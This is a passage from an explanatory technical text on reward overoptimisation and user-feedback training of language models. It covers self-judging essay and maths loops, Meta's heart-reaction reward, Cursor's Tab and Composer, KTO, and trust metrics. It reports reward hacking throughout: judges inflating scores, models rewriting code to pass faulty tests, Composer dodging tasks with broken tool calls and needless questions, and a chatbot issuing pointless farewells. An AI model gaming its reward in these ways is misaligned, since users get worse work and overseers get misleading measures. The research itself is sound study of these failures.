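If the variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Quality never falls, so this doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute those declines mostly to outputs unlike the ones in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

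Quality can also fall from the start of optimisation. In one version of Wahi's toy calculation, the scorer overrates the most common output, which makes up half of all draws and has a true value of zero. Both best-of-n and his stand-in for training lower average quality immediately, because they make an already common error more common.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of true reward inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. Wahi's account of the same analysis is more conditional, with four possible outcomes under different conditions: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. A developer can't tell from the score alone which of these is happening, so deciding when to stop requires a separate measure of quality.

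### Essays and tweets revised for a judge

A self-refinement loop can also steer outputs towards those a scorer overrates. *In-context reward hacking* happens when a model's revisions within a conversation raise its score while the quality of its output stays the same or falls.

Pan and colleagues looked for a gap between scores and quality in an experiment that edited 23 human-written essays over five rounds. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge. Each could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 editing runs per model.

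For comparison, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays with the same rubric. Three people graded each essay. Nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so the graders couldn't reward it for having improved since the last draft.

Human graders and GPT-3.5 gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5 then scored its own edited versions much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell later.

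Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay with the same rubric but without the earlier conversation. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. The model gave inflated scores only when it could see the history of the edits, so its general weaknesses as a grader can't fully explain the inflation.

The gap appeared when the author and the judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one could see more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history mattered less than whether both roles shared it. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, though the experiment doesn't directly test this. A developer could easily apply the finding by having a fresh copy of the judge grade each draft without the conversation.

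They contrast their work with a separate 2024 study, whose first author is also named Pan. In that study, a model repeatedly refined tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect outside the engagement goal, whereas the essay judge was wrong about qualities its rubric covered. The tweet study used simulated humans, so it doesn't show how real readers would have responded.

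### Wrong answers that judges accept

Essay grading involves taste, so some of the gap between the judge and the people could be ordinary disagreement. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) avoids this by using GSM8K problems, whose answers are whole numbers.

The main experiment applied self-rewarding training to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In each of two iterations, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without seeing the answer key.

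Zhou checked the results with what the paper calls a *hidden-anchor audit*, which compares how many answers the judge accepts with how many are right. The anchor is the set of correct answers. Zhou used it only for this comparison, and neither the judge nor the training process had access to it.

On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, averaged over three training runs, while the share that were correct went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

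A control run used exact match with the correct answers as the reward but kept the same training algorithm and data. The gap hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. The inflation therefore probably came from the judge's scores rather than the training method.

Training barely changed the number of wrong answers the model gave, but the original judge accepted more of them. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers before training and 89 percent after. The wrong answers it accepted also became shorter on average, so this judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

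Other judges accepted more of the wrong answers as well, although training had never used their scores. The figures below come from one of the three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
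| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge got worse, though the transfer was uneven and Llama's rate rose by only 9 points. Combining reward models is a common defence, but requiring three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their mistakes were independent, because they often made the same ones. When Zhou trained the model against all three judges together, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent.

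### How wide the gap can get

Zhou also gives a formula for the gap between the pass rate and accuracy. Write a for accuracy, f for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r for the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then:

Gap = (1 − a)·f − a·r ≤ 1 − a

If 20 percent of answers are correct, for example, the gap can't exceed 0.80. Zhou describes this bound as falsifiable, but at any single point in training it must hold, because no pass rate can exceed 1. The bound is testable only if it is calculated from accuracy before training, since it could then fail if training lowered accuracy. How close the gap comes to the bound is also an empirical finding. In the main experiment, the bound was 0.791 and the gap reached 0.735.

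Zhou deliberately left a lot of room for error in the main experiment. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept accuracy low. When the same 4-billion-parameter model could reason, its accuracy on a related set of maths problems was 0.836 and the gap was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 0.893 and the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. The main result is therefore evidence about tasks that a model usually gets wrong, and quoting the 0.74 gap as typical of self-judging models would be misleading.

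The problem also appeared in experiments that allowed normal reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and used its own judgments to choose among them. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. This resembles the support example, except that accuracy stayed nearly flat instead of collapsing. When an 8-billion-parameter model judged the same programs, the gap still reached 0.378.

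Zhou repeated the training experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, and three of five runs showed significant inflation. In the other two, the judge's pass rate didn't rise. The Llama model showed the same effect more weakly, which is consistent with its judge accepting few of its wrong answers to begin with.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful helped only a little. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, yet it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers produced after training. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first worked much better. The judge could still see the model's answer, but the system accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's written answer. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2 percent, and the judge's own answer was correct 97 percent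 of the time. A Llama judge with the same rule accepted 3.5 percent of wrong answers.

If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. The Qwen3 judge solved about 93 percent of these problems when it couldn't see the model's answer, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7 percent. The actual rate was 71.9 percent, so the judge can't have been working independently, even though Zhou had told it to recompute. Zhou concludes that seeing the model's answer biased the judge towards accepting it.

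The repair also prevented inflated scores when used as a training reward. In this version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the model's answer passed if it matched the judge's. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the model's accuracy at maths remained essentially flat.

Zhou attributes the improvement to committing first, but the repaired judge also differs in other ways. It requires an exact match instead of giving a score, which is a stricter test. It may also have had more computation. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens (word fragments), while the independent solver could reason for up to 2,048. A comparison with equal computation would show how much of the effect comes from the commitment itself.

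Having the judge answer first was less effective on the coding problems. It reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 with the 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which didn't benefit from answering first because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

These findings come from a single-author preprint, and the models Zhou trained had at most 14 billion parameters. The main experiments use school maths, and the before-and-after comparison for the repair uses only 128 questions. The repair also needs answers that a program can compare, but an application essay has no single correct version, and two good replies to a customer may share hardly any words. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests for open-ended work, but leaves this for future research.

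### Whether stronger models do better

Pan and colleagues found less reward hacking with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible. GPT-4 still gave higher scores than humans did, but the human scores rose in later rounds instead of falling. However, they compared only two models on one writing task. Both the author and the judge also changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so GPT-4 might have done better because it edited well, judged well, or both.

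Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the reward model and the policy separately. Larger reward models had smaller β coefficients, so quality held up better under optimisation. Policy size had much less effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

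Other work also suggests that larger models make better scorers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. Liu and colleagues conclude that models that reason better tend to judge better, especially in maths and coding.

Zhou's experiments complicate the claim. On the 128-question sample, with reasoning suppressed, four sizes of Qwen3 gave these results:

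| Model size | Accuracy before training | Pass rate after | Gap after | Gap as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 77% |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 88% |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 91% |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 92% |

The largest model got the most answers right before training, so it had the least room for a gap. Its gap was the smallest, which seems to support Pan and colleagues, but the raw gaps don't account for that difference in room. The last column does, by dividing each gap by its ceiling, the largest gap possible given the model's accuracy before training. By that measure, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones, and the largest came closest to its ceiling.

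Greater capability therefore seems to help because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on a given task and a stronger judge can check an answer by working it out. Neither helps much if the judge only considers whether the answer seems right. If developers give a better model harder work, it may also make many mistakes again, which could include convincing ones.

There is less evidence from more recent models. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both newer than the GPT-4 model in the essay study, can exploit flaws in how a task is specified by reflecting on their earlier attempts, with no training on such tasks. In the 2026 *COBALT* experiments, the latest models often rewrote their code to satisfy faulty tests. These results are evidence that stronger models still have the problem. To find out whether they have it less often, someone would need to run newer models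 of different strengths through the same loop and check the results against something the judge can't influence.

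## How user feedback becomes part of the reward

User feedback can give developers information that other scorers lack. A customer whose connection still drops knows that the assistant's advice failed, even if every judge model scored it highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists further reasons for companies to want this feedback: it is free to collect, satisfied users are good for business, and a model that learns from its users can adapt to each of them.

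### Three routes from users to the reward

Developers can treat users' behaviour as labels for a reward model, which then scores replies that no user has rated. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this for social chatbots from the company Chai Research in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions, then used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70 percent and user retention by more than 30 percent. Both figures measure engagement, so they don't show whether the conversations benefited users.

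Developers can also skip the reward model and use each person's response directly as the reward. Cursor trains Tab, its autocomplete model, this way. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

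0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual rule also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The calculation that updates the weights from these rewards assumes that the current model made the suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so these arrive quickly. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

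User data can also shape a model without being used to train it. A developer might train several versions with different reward weights, show each to a random group of users and keep the one with the best results. This randomised comparison on live users is called an *A/B test*. Companies use it to choose reward weights and to decide whether to release a model.

### Choosing a model by A/B test

Picking the winner of an A/B test is best-of-n selection applied to models instead of replies. It favours any trait that raises the metric, whether or not the developers wanted it.

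Suppose the internet provider trains eight versions of its support assistant and keeps the one whose customers most often click "this solved my problem". The versions' repair rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The versions also differ in friendliness, which doesn't affect repairs but adds variation to the click rate with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the winner's click rate will be about 3.2 points above a typical version's. Only about 0.6 of those points will come from better repairs, and the rest from friendliness.

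If the provider builds eight new versions from each winner and they vary in the same way, ten rounds will add about 32 points to the click rate and 6 to the repair rate. The repair rate still rises in this example because making replies friendlier doesn't make them less useful. If friendlier replies left out useful instructions, the repair rate could fall while every test showed an improvement.

The example also assumes that the provider measures click rates perfectly, but in a real test, luck tends to inflate the winner's measured lead. A company that has run such tests for years has optimised heavily for its metric, even if it never used the metric in training.

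### The signals and who gives them

Each common signal can have causes other than a good or bad output:

| User signal | What the user does | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | An easy or hopeless request, the user's mood |
| Reaction | Adds a heart or other emoji to a message | Politeness at the end of a chat |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks the better of two answers | A more attractive style |
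| Kept edit | Leaves the assistant's code in place | A bug nobody has noticed |
| Complaint | Objects to the answer or rephrases the request | A justified refusal |
| Return visit | Uses the product again later | Habit, a new need, no alternative |

Types of feedback also differ in how often users provide them. Every Tab suggestion is either accepted or not, but users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of its messages. Written reactions fall in between. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a free chatbot. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

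Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much more feedback. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained it. Their broader definition, which included rephrasing a request or asking for something the answer had left out, may explain part of the difference. Praise was rare in both studies.

When explicit feedback is scarce, developers may count a lack of response as a judgment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system similar to Tab, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds. The user may have disliked the suggestion or still been reading it.

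The people who do respond may be unusual, and the mix can change over time. On Meta's chatbot, hearts cluster in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that in LMSYS, a dataset collected on a site where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage harmful answers. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average, so the reliability of praise as a label can depend on the dataset.

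Feedback from more varied users seems to improve reward models. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets of equal size, one from ten times as many people as the other. The more diverse dataset consistently produced the better model.

### Turning written feedback into labels

To build their reward model, Peng and colleagues had a language model sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. After dropping the ambiguous middle level, they had about 186,000 examples labeled 1 to 4.

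The reward model estimates the probabilities that a response deserves a label above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number can be interpreted on its own, as the expected label.

Peng and colleagues describe the results as comparable or superior to those of conventional reward models, but this depends on the benchmark. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below seven of the eight models they compared it with. On the hardest part of another test, RM-Bench, where a well-styled response may be factually wrong, it scored 69.7, while the best of the other models scored 62.8. They suggest that users often complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would train a reward model to give less weight to length and polish.

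A small number of bad labels had a large effect. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels that reflected such objections, about 0.3 percent of the data. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred the justified refusal in 90.4 percent of test cases, up from 28.5 percent without them. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which the model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

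Training on written feedback has had mixed results. *WildFeedback* (2024) trained Phi 3, a small Microsoft language model, on data from real ChatGPT conversations and reports that its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3 to 34.9 percent. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that simply promoting praised responses and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

They also tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote answers that LMSYS users had criticised, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model given the complaint preferred the complaint-based answer in only 48 percent of cases, and without the complaint this fell to 19 percent. Training on complaint-based answers improved results on short, human-designed questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

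### Training on ratings that don't come in pairs

The Bradley–Terry formula requires two responses to the same prompt, but a customer usually sees one reply and may rate it. In a pair, both responses go to the same customer with the same problem, so an easy problem or a bad mood affects both equally and cancels out. These effects don't cancel in a single rating, so a thumbs-up could mean that the assistant wrote a good reply or that the customer had an easy problem. In a long conversation, it could even be a response to something the assistant wrote earlier.

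Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired comparisons, kept one random response from each pair and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred response than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't cover the problem that most live users never rate anything, because annotators had judged every pair.

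Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains the policy itself on single ratings without a separate reward model. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) start from how much training has changed the probability of a reply y to a prompt x:

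r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the original policy, so r is positive if the reply has become more likely. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, which is the average of r over the new policy's own replies. KTO then gives each rated reply a value:

Thumbs-up: v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))

Thumbs-down: v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to a number between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs weight good and bad examples. Training maximizes the average value.

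The reference point, z₀, discourages sweeping changes. If the assistant raised r for a liked reply by shifting all its replies in the same direction, z₀ would rise too, and the value would barely improve. The assistant has to learn what was specific to the replies people liked. Calculating z₀ exactly would require many new samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a reply to a different prompt and averaging r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero.

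Examples far from the reference point have little influence. With β = 0.1, a thumbs-up reply whose r is 40 above or below z₀ has about 7 percent as much influence on the policy as one at z₀. A long reply can have an r this large because r adds up over every word. If a thumbs-up reply is far below the reference point, the rating may be a misclick, and ignoring it is then correct. But the reply may also be good and hard to learn, in which case KTO will tend to underfit.

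The weights compensate for an imbalance between good and bad ratings. With n_D good and n_U bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend:

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

KTO's default weights for thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equal, and the recommended range gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones. If the support assistant collected 1,000 thumbs-up and 4,000 thumbs-down, the provider could set the thumbs-down weight, λ_U, to 1 and the thumbs-up weight, λ_D, to between 4 and 6. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest the opposite balance for tasks such as preventing toxic replies, where avoiding bad outputs matters most. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO differently, saying that a thumbs-down should count for more than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly than gains.

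The researchers compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO did better than one trained with DPO, even after they discarded 90 percent of the good examples from KTO's training data. In another test, KTO used only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72 percent. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63.1 percent of the time, against 60.0 percent for DPO, and each figure had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. KTO therefore did about as well with much less data. All the labels came from existing preference datasets, so the tests provide little evidence of how KTO copes with live thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

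When users disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. If 60 percent of customers like a long explanation and 40 percent dislike it, training pushes the assistant towards long explanations for everyone. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unfair under many theories of fairness, and that people's preferences may become more alike as they use such models.

KTO can also be used in an outer loop. Williams and colleagues had simulated users rate each new version of a model, then ran KTO on those ratings to produce the next version. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts KTO to programming.

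### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta give one of the most detailed public accounts of including user reactions in a chatbot's reward. They first looked for a signal that correlated with users coming back. Meta AI chatbot users whose first-day share of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both give more hearts and return more often. Based on these results, the researchers chose the heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, as their signal.

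The researchers then trained a classifier to predict hearts. They used a million responses, each with up to ten turns of conversation, labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Because hearts are very rare, they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10 percent. On later conversations, the classifier gave a response with a heart a higher score than one without about 85 percent of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, and filtering the data barely helped.

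The classifier became one of three rewards for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The other two scored helpfulness and safety and came from expert annotators' judgments. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses and trained on the selected one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The researchers trained three versions, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for love. They compared the versions in a live A/B test with about a million prompts each, and measured helpfulness and safety separately on fixed sets of prompts:

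| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violation rate | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate. The 95 percent confidence interval is from below 1 percent to about 19 percent for the smaller increase, and from about 19 to 37 percent for the larger one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the test assigned whole users to versions and one user can leave many hearts.

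Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, so its scores have no natural zero, and the differences between scores are more informative. If the published scores are on the formula's usual scale, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56 percent of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means about 52 percent.

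The most visible change was a brighter tone, with more exclamation marks but almost no change in length. Both versions trained on love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest love weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with another farewell.

The farewells came from the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The user may have been thanking the assistant for the whole conversation, but the label was attached to the last message. The classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the policy then produced farewells in conversations that were not ending.

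The extra farewells can account for only a small part of the gain in hearts. Even if every additional response with a "bye" received hearts at twice the normal rate, the increase in such responses from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would raise total hearts by about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. A filter that removed needless goodbyes would therefore have left most of the effect of the heart reward in place, including any part that made responses less helpful.

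The researchers reported visible reward hacking only at the highest love weight, although farewells had nearly tripled at the lower one. They found trying several weights a practical way to limit the problem. They also suggested rewarding love only when the helpfulness score is high. This should allow "bye" when a user is leaving and discourage it elsewhere.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor also uses live user responses as a direct reward for Composer, according to the company's own account, which Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026. Each five-hour cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is so noisy that improvement requires large batches, and that training on responses to older versions would increase the risk of overoptimisation.

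In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the reward used the same signals, these gains mainly show that training improved the signals it targeted. The faster responses alone may also have prevented some complaints.

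Tab's simplified reward helps explain why Composer cheated by making broken tool calls and asking needless clarifying questions. Suppose an agent gets 0.75 for work the user accepts, −0.25 for work the user rejects, and 0 for doing nothing. If it has a 10 percent chance of completing a task acceptably, attempting the task earns an average of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so the agent scores higher by doing nothing. This is intended for Tab, because users don't want suggestions they will probably reject. But a user who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it to try, and broken tool calls and needless questions let it avoid trying without a penalty.

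Penalising broken calls was simple because nobody wants them. Clarifying questions are harder, since a good assistant should ask one when a request is ambiguous. According to Jackson and colleagues, further questions kept increasing the reward, however many the assistant had already asked. They changed the reward but don't describe how.

Composer now typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring fewer but clearer judgments, because users will be assessing a finished result. That could make rewards more accurate, but each judgment would cover many actions, so it would be harder to tell which ones to credit.

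### What users add that annotators miss

Han and colleagues argue that the company guidelines annotators follow may not match what everyday users care about. Among the most common uses of Meta AI, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. It is hard to write a guideline for what will comfort a particular person, but that person can judge the result immediately. However, people also leave most of their hearts in these three kinds of conversation, so the reward may have improved them while making uses where satisfied people rarely react worse.

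A similar argument applies to programming. Jackson and colleagues point out that a simulated training environment can copy the user's computer quite faithfully, but the person who directs the work is much harder to simulate.

Meta's classifier also predicted real reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. A developer could use such a classifier to reject a disappointing model before any user tried it. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

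None of the ten models had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate once a model was trained on them. The three-way test offers some evidence that they did. Training on the classifier raised its average score by 18 percent at the lower love weight and 33 percent at the higher one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. The live gains were smaller, but the differences are within the margins of error. The classifier still predicted hearts fairly well while the helpfulness score fell. A more accurate classifier would not have solved this problem, because hearts were an incomplete measure of what users needed. Han and colleagues propose exploring other user signals next, such as retention and trust, but they don't say how they would measure trust.

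## What trust metrics measure

Developers who want to reward trust must first choose what to measure. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which draws on research into systems such as autopilots and factory controls, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a chatbot's advice. Trust affects reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may prefer to do the job by hand.

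*Trustworthiness* is how much trust a system deserves, which Lee and See equate with its actual capability. *Calibration* is the match between trust and capability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

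Lee and See add that good trust also has resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If customers give every version of the support assistant five or six out of seven, their ratings have poor resolution, and the provider can't learn much from them. Specificity means trusting different functions, or the same function at different times, to different degrees. A customer might sensibly trust the assistant about router settings but not about billing, and an average score would hide this.

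### Two assistants that are right equally often

For a system that gives advice, appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. People can fail at this in two ways:

Over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

Under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose the internet provider tests two versions of its support assistant, A and B, and both are right 80 percent of the time. Customers accept 95 percent of A's right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. B writes more persuasively, so customers accept 99 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. An accepted right answer earns 1 point. An accepted wrong answer loses 3 points, because the customer spends an evening on a useless repair. Rejected answers score 0.

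| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 5% | 1% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 90% |
| Right answers accepted, share of all answers | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 |
| Wrong answers accepted, share of all answers | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 |
| Acceptance rate | 82% | 97% |
| Value per answer | 0.76 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.58 | 0.792 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.25 |

If the provider treats acceptance as trust and keeps the version that is accepted more often, it will choose B, which is worth less than half as much to customers. This result doesn't depend on the high penalty for an error, since B is better only if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is below about 0.27 points. With the penalty at 3 points, B would be better if both assistants were right more than about 97.8 percent of the time, because there would be few errors to catch. The example leaves out the effort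 of checking, which would reduce A's lead.

At the same acceptance rate, the value per answer can vary widely depending on which answers customers accept. If A's customers still accepted 82 percent of its answers but chose them at random, the value per answer would fall from 0.58 to 0.16.

Published measures with similar names can also differ. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 7 percent for A and 19 percent for B. The measure helps estimate harm, but it depends on the assistant's accuracy as well as the user's judgment. If B were right 98 percent of the time and its customers behaved as before, its false trust would drop to about 2 percent, while its over-reliance would still be 90 percent.

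### Questionnaires

Many researchers measure trust with a twelve-item questionnaire from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Jian and colleagues built it from words people associate with trust, starting with 138 from dictionaries and earlier questionnaires. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English sorted these and suggested others. Another 120 people rated how closely the remaining words were related to trust or distrust. A further group judged how similar 30 of the words were, pair by pair. Jian and colleagues grouped the words by these judgments and turned the groups into statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", which people rate from 1 to 7.

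Some of the groups were odd. The item "The system is reliable", for example, represents a group that contains friendship and love as well as reliability and honesty. Another item, "I am familiar with the system", measures familiarity, which grows with use regardless of the system's quality. If a researcher averages the twelve items, a user whose familiarity rating rises from 1 to 7 gains half a point of "trust" without thinking any better of the system.

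Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal and wanted someone to vary the quality of a system to see whether ratings and use changed. According to an expert review in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires, the paper didn't report how words became statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements themselves. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A developer could still use it to compare two versions of a product, but an average of 5.5 out of 7 may not mean that users trust the product much.

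Asking people about trustworthiness instead doesn't solve the problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay participants rated 15 predictions from an AI system for how much they trusted each one, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, and they correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.87 and 0.91 respectively, so participants were giving nearly the same opinion three times. Someone would have to check the predictions to find out whether they deserved to be trusted.

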